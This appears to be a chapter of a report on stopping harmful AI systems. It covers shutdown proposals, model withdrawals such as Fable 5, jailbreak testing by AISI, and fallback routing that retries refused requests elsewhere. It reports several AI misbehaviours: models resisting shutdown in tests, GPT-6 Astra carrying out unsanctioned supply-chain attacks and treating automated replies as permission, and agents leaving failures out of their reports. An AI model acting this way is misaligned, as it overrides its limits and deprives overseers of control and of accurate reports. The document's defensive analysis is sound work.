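The middle column excludes agents that refused the task before reaching the message, and the results behind its figures vary widely. AutoGuard halted 98 percent of the Grok 4.3 agents that read pages as images, but an average of only 16 percent of agents instructed to ignore such messages. Across all four messages, agents stopped an average of 46 percent of the time on GPT-5.2 and 9 percent on Gemma 4. Without a message, Gemma 4 agents completed 99.5 percent of the harmful tasks, the highest rate of any model.

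The failures among harmless agents, shown in the right-hand column, are a bigger obstacle to using these messages. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a website, all running on GPT-5.2, and ten of them are malicious. AutoGuard halts about half of all malicious attempts on this model, so it would stop about five. It would also cause about 560 harmless agents to fail at tasks they would otherwise have completed. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting the messages to sensitive pages. A site might accept these failures on a page that nobody has a good reason to send an agent to, such as one for exporting every customer's data, but they would be unreasonable on an ordinary shop's product pages.

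The results are also optimistic because every agent that reached the second page saw the message, whereas in practice some agents would never visit the right page or would discard that part of it. Each figure comes from a single run, and the benchmark measured whether agents stopped, not whether they caused harm. For now, site owners can protect a website better by requiring a login and limiting what each account can do, because those controls work even if the agent ignores them.

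### An agent that seeks its own shutdown

Some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in controlled tests, although Perez cautions that many of these tests were artificial and that nobody knows how common the behaviour is in ordinary use. Telling an agent to allow shutdown is therefore not enough, and stopping it has to depend on controls it can't change, such as keys that someone else can revoke. Agents can also be too willing to stop. Perez describes one that deleted its own files and gave up its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The system therefore needs to verify who sent a stop command, as with any other powerful command.

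Theorists expect a capable agent to resist shutdown because it usually can't achieve its goal, whatever that is, once someone has switched it off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops an unusual proposal, also discussed in a few earlier papers, in which developers would make shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work only its second choice.

The AI would run inside two nested barriers, with an off switch between them. The developers make the outer barrier as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry them is enough to get through it. An AI with such an ability reaches the switch and turns itself off, while one without it can't reach the switch and settles for the useful work. For example, if the developers are worried about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a web page that shuts the AI down when it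 visits, and tell the AI the address.

Conitzer also sets out what a proof that this is safe would have to assume. Describe each AI by a list of its abilities, and let c be any dangerous list. The assumptions are:

1. There is a weaker list, a, that is enough to get through the inner barrier.
2. Before the developers build c, they build and fully test some AI with abilities b, where a < b < c.
3. That AI does go straight to the switch and press it.
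4. The developers then stop building stronger AIs.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody ever builds c, because an earlier AI would have switched itself off and the developers would have stopped there. The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, which Conitzer admits are strong.

Each of these assumptions could fail. The developers might overlook a dangerous ability and provide no way through the inner barrier for it. Abilities might jump from below a to above c in one step, with no tested model in between. Training might produce an AI that only appears to want shutdown, or one that insists on finishing its other work first. And a company that has spent a great deal on a model that keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner barrier and try again. Perez thinks no engineer can ensure that the company resists this temptation.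 This last assumption seems the weakest, because it depends on commercial restraint just when the model has turned out to be more capable than expected.

Conitzer raises other objections himself. An AI that wants above all to be off might do a lot of damage while trying to shut itself down, for example by creating other AIs to make sure it stays off. It might waste its time looking for the switch. People might depend on it for years before it finds a way to shut itself down. He proposes the valve as an addition to other safeguards and warns that it shouldn't give developers the confidence to charge ahead.

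The danger the proposal addresses is also different from the one in the migration. An agent that copies the wrong expiry dates has no worrying abilities, so it would never trigger the switch and would go on copying them until someone revoked its keys.

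## Withdrawing a whole model from service

The backup company can stop its own agent by revoking the agent's keys. If the fault is in the model itself, though, every other company that uses the model has the same problem, and only the provider can stop them all at once. Unless people have downloaded the weights, the provider can do this within hours. The operation has five parts:

1. Block new requests. The provider makes its endpoints reject the model's name and any alias that points to it. The same model may also run in the provider's own app and on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and someone has to close each of these separately.
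2. End running sessions. A block on new requests doesn't affect an answer that is half streamed, a batch that is waiting in a queue, or tool calls that an agent has already issued.
3. Move callers to another version. The provider can return an error that names a replacement, or redirect the requests itself. A redirect keeps more services running, but on a model that the callers may not have tested.
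4. Preserve evidence. Investigators need the weights, the classifiers, the settings and the logs as they were. Logs also expire while a model is offline. Anthropic kept customers' data for Claude Fable 5 for 30 days, so a record from its release on 9 June 2026 would have expired on 9 July unless someone suspended the deletion.
5. Set conditions for return. Someone has to decide what evidence would justify switching the model back on, and who will check it.

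Often the provider can do something milder than withdrawing the model.

| Measure | What users lose | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back to an earlier version | Recent improvements | The earlier version may have the same fault, or others |
| Disable one feature | One ability, such as editing images | Users may reach the ability another way |
| Withdraw the model | Everything the model did | Services that depend on it stop |

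### GPT-4o: a rollback

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users on Friday, 25 April 2025. OpenAI says it knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it quickly reduced the flattery by changing the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

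Rolling back was an easy choice. The same people had been using the previous version a week earlier, so hardly anyone lost anything they depended on. OpenAI found it harder to notice the problem, because the model had done well in automated tests and in trials with small groups of users, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery. A few expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

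### Grok: a disabled feature

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X were asking xAI's Grok to edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly as replies. On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images through these replies. Everyone else could still edit images with a button on X, in the separate Grok app and on Grok's website. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok entirely that weekend.

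On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes for anyone, including subscribers. Reporters who tried the standalone Grok app over the next few days found that it still did.

The first restriction therefore covered only one of at least four routes, and anyone who paid could still use that one. A payment record may help the police find an abuser later, but it does not help the woman in the picture. To disable a feature reliably, a provider has to block it at a point that every request passes through, such as the image model's endpoint.

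### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a full withdrawal

Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, but it has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. The times for 12 June in the table are in Eastern Time and come from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios relied on an Anthropic source for the phone call.

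| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take them down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export-control directive |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
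| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The directive barred every foreign national from using the models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it also restricted exports of the models to any location outside the country. Blocking everyone abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as a French engineer in Boston. The API key identifies only the backup company, so to answer a single question from that company's help page, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of the customer who typed it, with whom it has no contact.

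Anthropic could therefore lawfully answer only requests that it could attribute to an American in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. A nationality check that fails closed blocks everyone if it always returns "unknown". Anthropic could have blocked fewer people if it had collected nationalities beforehand, but a firm that sells backup software would then have had to check passports before its assistant could answer a question.

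The government gave more than one reason for the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, emphasised a jailbreak. According to Lawfare's summary of his account, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards and obtain a working cyber weapon. In that account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and imposed the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused. A senior official similarly complained in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had not taken the request seriously enough. A source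 close to Anthropic said in the same report that its executives had been in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

Anthropic replied that the letter contained no details of the security concern. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no company could release one. It did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts.

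By the end of June, Anthropic had more evidence. It acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a vulnerability. Every model it then tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous autumn. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, and anyone with a copy of the Amazon report could repeat the test. The government has published no technical finding. On the public evidence, Anthropic seems to be right about this particular bypass.

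The government has a better case about the first few hours. Officials had a report of a jailbreak in a model that was very good at hacking, and they could not be expected to rely on the word of the company selling it. But their order was poorly matched to the danger. If Anthropic had been able to separate the users covered by the order from everyone else, an American criminal inside the country would have kept full access to the model, including the jailbreak. S&P Global (2026) reported that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, whose bureau administers export controls, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required.

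Fable 5 returned to service with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and set up round-the-clock monitoring of jailbreak reports. It is also drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion, which favors Anthropic's side of the dispute. But if the government had agreed to such a scale in advance, officials could have used it to assess the report on 12 June.

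### How often anyone stops a harmful system

A stop within hours is unusual. Perez took 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He used 80 to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 972 of the remaining 1,213, or about 80 percent, nothing interrupted the system while it was doing harm.

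Companies themselves decided to withdraw or suspend the system in 76 of the 241 cases with a stop, making this the most common kind. Agencies ordered 58 stops and courts 41, while platforms or cloud providers cut off 34 systems. Only 32 stops were technical cutoffs inside the system, which is what people usually imagine when they hear "kill switch".

Perez then asked what could have stopped the other 972. In 340, someone had a means of stopping the system but didn't use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible but something necessary was missing, which he classed as either legal or institutional authority or technology that hadn't been built yet.

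| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| All | 506 | 126 | 80% |

Autonomy also mattered. Authority was the missing element in only 14 percent of cases involving systems that act over many steps with little supervision. A new law alone would therefore do little about a runaway agent if nobody has built a way to stop it.

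These figures are best treated as rough. The two models agreed in 80 percent of cases on what stopped a system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. That 60 percent corresponds to 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez also picked 24 hard cases on which the models had agreed, rechecked them, and changed five.

The main result depends heavily on how Perez coded deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms. He counted them as cases of missing authority, although he also recorded that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. If all 236 informational cases in the first column moved to the second, the overall share missing authority would fall from 80 percent to 43 percent. Moving all of them is an extreme assumption, but a reader who considers deepfakes a technical problem can expect a figure well below 80 percent.

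Because the database lists things that went wrong, a provider that notices a fault early and quietly rolls back a model will rarely appear in it. It also omits the harm done by stopping systems that should have stayed on, so it can't show that more stops would be better on balance.

### Who may order a withdrawal

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found binding requirements about stopping in seven. These are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's AI law, and two instruments each from China and South Korea. Thirteen of the forty are very similar American state laws on companion chatbots. Counting those as one would make it seven out of 28, still a small share. Only the EU law, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean instruments provide for stopping a system in operation. The other four act on a service or on someone's right to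 use it.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each have a framework under which they may delay or withhold a dangerous model, but Perez finds no commitment in any of these frameworks about how to stop one that is already running.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it, under Article 93 of the AI Act. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Perez found no other binding provision that applies to the general-purpose model underneath a product. Providers could probably obey such an order more easily than the American one, because it would concern a market, and sorting accounts by billing country is much easier than sorting people by nationality.

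No American law on AI gives an official the power to withdraw a whole model from service. California came close with SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and every derivative under their control, and to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The state offices that receive incident reports under SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have no authority to interrupt a model. Informal pressure can work without legal authority. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though under protest.

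The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July 2026, would require developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after an incident, and the developer would have to preserve the weights and records. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and brought in at least $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

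The kill-switch bill may not cover the Hugging Face break-in or the Fable 5 affair, although *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as a response to both. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, which is where the break-in began. It also applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and the test involved an unreleased model. Fable 5 may fall outside the bill because it was three days old on 12 June and had earned nothing the year before. The bill could still cover such a model if the department's rules treated successive models as one system.

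Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes the bill. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he argues that the government is very unlikely to be able to use it quickly against a cyber intrusion and far more likely to misuse it, and that companies would do the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. His first point has some force, since Hugging Face's own staff and software stopped the break-in before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. The risk of misuse is a less convincing reason to have no law, because the government has already shut down a model without one, using a power meant for exports. A statute could at least define when a shutdown is allowed and require lesser measures first.

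In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, after which he would have to reintroduce it. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that the Republican Brett Guthrie also supports requiring a kill switch, so the bill has some chance of passing, although very little time remains.

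### The cost of stopping and of not stopping

Suppose withdrawing a popular model costs its users $20 million a day, and officials fear that a jailbreak will lead to an attack costing $10 billion. A day's withdrawal is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of the attack by more than 0.2 percentage points (20 million ÷ 10 billion). Officials who know almost nothing about the jailbreak could reasonably believe that it does. Over 19 days, the length of the Fable 5 outage, the cost reaches $380 million, and the whole withdrawal is worthwhile only if it reduces the chance by more than 3.8 points.

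Only attacks that the withdrawal prevents should count in favor of it. If nine out of ten attackers could do as well with another public model, the jailbreak has to be ten times as dangerous to justify the same amount of time offline. Anthropic's comparison with other models is therefore the most important evidence in the dispute, and testers could have run much of it within a day or two. A sensible law would let an official order a short withdrawal on weak evidence, but the withdrawal would end automatically unless someone produced better evidence within a few days.

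The harm from withdrawing a model also depends on what users have built with it. Replacing a flattering chatbot with last week's version does almost no harm. If a hospital's software relies on one model to sort urgent messages, an abrupt withdrawal could injure someone on the first night. The provider should prefer a rollback or a disabled feature there, unless the model is endangering patients.

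### What callers need to keep running

The backup company can do most of its preparation before a withdrawal. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig recommends finding every place where a company's software calls the model, including through aliases, routing rules, fallbacks and other vendors' products. The help-page assistant is easy to find, but the company might overlook another firm's billing tool that uses the same model without advertising it.

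It also needs a substitute that it has already tested with the past support questions and 300 requests for attack instructions it used on the first model. Greenberg Traurig adds that contracts and rules on data may require a review before any switch. Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so Claude Opus 4.8 would have been enough then. A model from a second provider would also cover an outage or an order that affects all of Anthropic.

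Anthropic's automatic fallback would not have helped, because only a classifier's flag starts it. The company's own program has to make the switch:

```
for model in TESTED_MODELS:
    reply = send(question, model)
    if reply.error_code in MODEL_GONE_CODES:
        warn_staff(model)
        continue
    return handle(reply)

return fixed_answer(question) or pass_to_staff("no model")
```

Here `handle` is the corrected program from earlier, which passes refusals to staff. The loop moves to the next model only when the current one is unavailable. If it also moved on after a refusal, it would send an attacker's question to one provider after another until some model answered it. If no model is left, the program uses the table of fixed messages about each version, which needs no AI.

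Fable 5 went offline at about 10 p.m. on a Friday in Washington, or 4 a.m. on Saturday in Paris, so a plan that relied on an engineer noticing would have failed for many companies. All its users also needed a substitute at once. The backup company should therefore arrange a rate limit on its second model high enough for all its traffic, and rehearse the switch on a busy day.

Companies also need to test a restored model before switching back to it. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, it had the same name, and apparently the same weights, but a stricter classifier. A company that switched back without checking could have found its assistant declining harmless questions about version 4.2 that it had answered in June.

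## Harmful outputs that these measures do not prevent

Every stop described so far starts when a person or a program detects a problem, and it works only on a system that somebody controls. Harmful outputs therefore get through if an attacker evades the check, if no single request looks harmful, or if the request goes to a model with weaker checks or none. Some harmful answers break no rule, so checks don't flag them. Providers and testers also sometimes deliberately switch off the public safeguards.

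### Attackers who get past the checks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models and tries to break their safeguards, often with the developer's cooperation. By December 2025, when it published AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tried. The jailbroken models answered forbidden questions almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards, so an attacker lost little by using a jailbreak. The time it took to find one varied a great deal:

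| Safeguards tested | Time the experts needed | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, a leading model | 10 minutes | A publicly known weakness still worked |
| Biology, a leading model released six months later | Over 7 hours | The testers had to develop a new jailbreak |
| Cybersecurity, GPT-5.5 | About 6 hours | The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied |
| Cybersecurity, GPT-5.6 | Often a matter of hours | The testers could read the monitor's reasoning |

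The biology results come from the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the GPT-5.5 test, and Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports how long it took. OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 result in its own system card.

The rows don't form a single trend, because the subjects and the testers' access differed. The first two show a roughly fortyfold increase in effort, but they cover only two models and one of the most heavily defended subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, breaking one model's biology safeguards took about five hours, and AISI generally found safeguards on other subjects much easier to break. AISI also found almost no relation between a model's capability and how well it resists attack, with capability accounting for less than 10 percent of the variation. Resistance depended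 on how much work the company had put into its safeguards.

Newer models are not always harder to jailbreak. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6. But Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI admitting that its next models resisted jailbreaks less well in some respects. OpenAI responded by adjusting which high-risk requests those models refuse.

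AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6, including some that worked throughout long hacking tasks. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expects to find similar ones. A real attacker would probably have needed longer than AISI did, because OpenAI had shown the testers the exact wording of its policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. A configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards.

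Making jailbreaks harder probably stops many people, even if it doesn't stop experts. Someone acting on impulse is unlikely to spend seven hours on a jailbreak, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its own staff.

OpenAI adds that serious misuse takes many exchanges. A cyberattack needs dozens to hundreds of them, so it becomes very difficult if each requires its own jailbreak. If an attack takes 100 steps and the jailbreak for each step works nine times in ten, the chance that all 100 work at the first attempt is about 1 in 38,000 (0.9<sup>100</sup>). The attacker can retry a failed step, but that takes time and adds flags to their account. A universal jailbreak undermines this argument because the attacker can use the same one throughout, so AISI's success on long tasks is more worrying than its success on single questions.

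Attackers can also share a universal jailbreak. After one expert has worked on it for six hours, a thousand people can copy it in a minute. Deterrence depends on how quickly the provider finds and blocks the shared version. The provider can fairly reliably fix a weakness once it knows about it. With the safeguards on, OpenAI's best automated attack on GPT-5.6 initially solved 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and it solved none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

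A model's answer can also depend on who the user claims to be. In October, The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reported a test in which the London organisation Tech Against Terrorism put 627 requests that would help someone plan an attack to 134 models. Only two models passed, both provisionally, even though users who claimed to be terrorists got a usable answer in just under 2 percent of cases. For users who claimed to be safety researchers, the figure was 16.9 percent. Anyone can falsely claim to be a researcher, so a provider that wants to treat researchers differently has to verify who they are.

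### Harm spread over many requests

Someone preparing a fraud might ask for a polite payment reminder, then a translation of it, then a summary of how companies approve invoices. An honest bookkeeper might make the same three requests. A classifier that evaluates each request separately has no good basis for flagging any of them, and lowering its threshold would mainly block legitimate requests.

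The evidence is in the combination. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and there are five kinds of request that attackers are ten times as likely to make as other people. Each such request multiplies the odds that the account belongs to an attacker by ten:

| Requests of this kind seen in one account | Odds of an attacker | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
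| 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 5 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

If the attacker makes the five requests from five accounts, each account stays at 0.1 percent. A security researcher may also make all five requests in one afternoon, so a provider that suspended everyone in the last row would suspend many researchers.

If an account exceeds its risk thresholds in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI may refer it for a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person, who can look for repeated attempts or a gradual move towards something harmful. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI improved its safeguards' use of context from several conversations. It also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

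An attacker can avoid account monitoring by opening more accounts, and verified access makes that harder. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from the programmer who wrote it or from a thief. OpenAI therefore gives vetted defenders more help than it gives the public. It runs a similar programme for biology. Approved users remain subject to monitoring, and OpenAI still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help.

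These measures also reduce people's privacy. Monitoring an account over time requires records that a zero-data-retention contract prohibits. Verified access attaches a real name to those records, so a leak could show which engineer had asked about a flaw in which power company's software. A provider can limit the damage by storing risk scores instead of full conversations and by keeping identity documents in a separate system, but someone who wants to appeal a suspension may need the conversations.

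OpenAI acknowledges that restrictions of this kind have also made good-faith work harder. When its cybersecurity programme began, the most permissive access was by invitation. The biology programme accepts eligible organisations, so it is little use to students or to researchers without an employer. Access can also shrink. At the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI planned to reduce cybersecurity refusals only for Daybreak Red, a smaller group that it approves separately. A defender who had built tools around the earlier access might have to apply again.

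A verified identity doesn't prove good intentions, and thieves can take over a verified account. These measures also don't stop someone who sends each part of a plan to a different provider. The providers could detect that only by sharing information about their customers, which would make the privacy problem much worse. Verified access seems worth its drawbacks for a few subjects, such as advanced hacking and work on dangerous viruses, where few people need detailed help and misuse could do severe harm, but clearly not for routine tasks such as payment reminders.

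### Retrying a refused request elsewhere

When one provider refuses a request, the caller can send it to another, and several services do this automatically. The gateway OpenRouter lets callers list models in order of preference. Its *Model Fallbacks* explains that by default any error can move the request to the next model, including a rate limit, an outage or a refusal by content moderation. The example in the documentation lists a Claude model first and a 13-billion-parameter model from another developer second. The response names the model that answered, so the caller can see the switch, but the first provider has no record of it.

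OpenRouter also accepts a fallbacks setting in the same format as Anthropic's, but handles the retries itself. It does not apply Anthropic's permitted list or Anthropic's rule that only a classifier's refusal starts a fallback. A programmer who moves the backup company's assistant from Anthropic's endpoint to OpenRouter's could therefore change the assistant's safety behaviour without changing the fallbacks setting.

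Retrying a refused request on a second model can be useful because classifiers flag many harmless questions, which the second model may answer. OpenRouter considers the choice of model the caller's decision, so it switches models only if the caller supplies a list. A refusal written as ordinary text may not trigger a retry, because it isn't an error.

Retrying a refused request with other providers helps an attacker more than it helps most harmless callers. Suppose five providers each refuse 95 percent of harmful requests, and their errors are independent. A program that tries all five gets an answer 23 percent of the time (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>), compared with 5 percent from any one of them. Overlapping errors would lower that figure, because the other providers would be more likely to catch a request that one of them catches. Shared blind spots therefore help the defender here, although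 they weaken a stack of checks at one endpoint. The weakest provider still matters most. If one of the five answers half of all harmful requests, the program will succeed at least half the time.

Companies can avoid the problem by treating refusals and outages separately. LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to many providers, has separate lists of fallback models for content-policy errors, inputs that are too long, and all other errors, as described in its documentation, *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)*. The backup company could fill in the last list and leave the first empty, which would have the same effect as the loop it wrote to prepare for a withdrawn model. On OpenRouter, it should not use the automatic list for questions from the public, and should make the switch in its own program. A gateway could help by not retrying refusals in the most dangerous categories, such as biology,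 unless the caller has verified access. This would inconvenience biologists, but much less than blocking every retry would inconvenience everyone else.

### Models that run without an endpoint

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run them on their own computer, where no provider checks the requests. The developer may have trained the model to refuse, but AISI found that basic techniques can remove this training cheaply. The user can also switch off any separate classifier that came with the model. The developer can't recall copies that other people already have or repair weaknesses in them.

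Tech Against Terrorism tested 13 models whose refusals had already been removed, and all 13 failed. It also found that people can strip the safety measures from leading models within three days. A developer's own refusal rates for a downloadable model are therefore a poor guide to what the model will do after release.

Closed endpoints can still delay misuse if downloadable models are less capable. AISI's latest estimate is that two downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. If the latest gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, a downloadable model with similar hacking ability would appear between January and April 2027. This projection is rough because it is based on only two models, and a lag in average scores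 doesn't show when any particular dangerous ability will arrive.

AISI calls this delay an adaptation buffer, and it is probably the best argument for guarding closed models when similar ones will soon be free to download. The backup company could use a few months' head start to find the flaws in its software and get customers to install the repaired version. But the buffer helps only if defenders can and do use the closed model during that time, which they can't if its safeguards refuse them as often as they refuse attackers.

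Developers of downloadable models can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for anyone to uncover later. AISI reports early evidence that this can work without damaging useful abilities, but it is unclear how precisely developers can do it. Tech Against Terrorism also wants sites that host modified models to hide those that fail an independent test from search results, and to verify the identity of anyone who wants them. This would inconvenience casual users, but a determined person would only need to find one copy elsewhere.

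### Harm that breaks no rule

The earlier false answer, that version 4.2 is safe and the customer need do nothing, would pass the format check and every check described since. It involves no forbidden tool call and contains nothing that a classifier for cyberattacks or violence would flag, so the company's program would display it and mark the question as resolved. No stop would trigger, because every stop depends on a comparison with a rule, and each comparison would give the correct result, but no rule compares the answer with the facts about version 4.2.

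These measures also do not prevent bad advice. A chatbot can politely encourage someone to leave a job, put their savings into one company's shares or ignore a symptom while staying within its required format and permissions.

Filters cover only the categories that somebody chose. Callers of Google's Gemini API can adjust five filters, which cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to get round the filters. None of them checks whether an answer is true or advice is sound. They are also off by default on current models, because Google considers the models' own behaviour adequate for most uses. A video game company may want them off because its characters threaten each other, but a company that never reads the settings page gets the same configuration for a children's homework helper. Google discloses the default, but the disclosure protects users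 only if a programmer acts on it.

Agents can cause a similar problem when they report on their own work. OpenAI found that its GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles from their reports. For example, the agent that moves 80,000 accounts might report that it has finished but not mention 200 that it failed to copy. It would have stayed within its permissions, and the staff would have no reason to press the stop button.

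The best response is to turn as much of this as possible into rules. The backup company can check "fixed_in" and "affected" against its own table of versions before the program shows an answer, which would catch the false answer. It can also count the accounts in the new database instead of trusting the agent's report. These checks work when someone knows the correct answer independently, and they often take little effort then.

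For other questions, the company could have a second model look for errors. Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers a month, 100 of them wrong, and the checker flags 70 percent of the wrong answers and 2 percent of the correct ones. Staff would have to review 268 answers a month to find 70 errors. The checker would miss the other 30, probably including the most plausible ones, since two models often make the same mistake. More checking also would not settle questions such as whether a customer should leave her job.

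### Tests and internal use without the public safeguards

The classifiers at a public endpoint may be absent when a provider's own staff or outside testers use the model. This makes sense for testing, because if a classifier blocks every attempt, testers don't learn what the model can do, and an attacker who later gets past the classifier will find out first.

For AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers switched off Astra's cyber classifiers and asked it to complete a security test in a simulated environment, to see whether it would attack targets outside the test. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by tampering with software they rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed one in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6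 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Astra still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Any company that pauses agents for human approval should make sure that silence or a standard message can't count as approval. The test's main weakness is that Astra may have noticed that it was in a simulation and behaved differently because of it.

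Another test shows what the public safeguards have to block. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, used a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. A setup error made the task easier than planned by giving the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Because the safeguards were off, the result shows what an employee, a tester or an escaped agent might have available, rather than what a customer could do through the public endpoint.

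Some tests have harmed people who weren't involved in them. The attack on Hugging Face began in an OpenAI evaluation. In August, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its evaluations had used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. The victims in such cases aren't the ones calling the API, so they receive no response with a stop reason, and nothing the API discloses to its customers would warn them.

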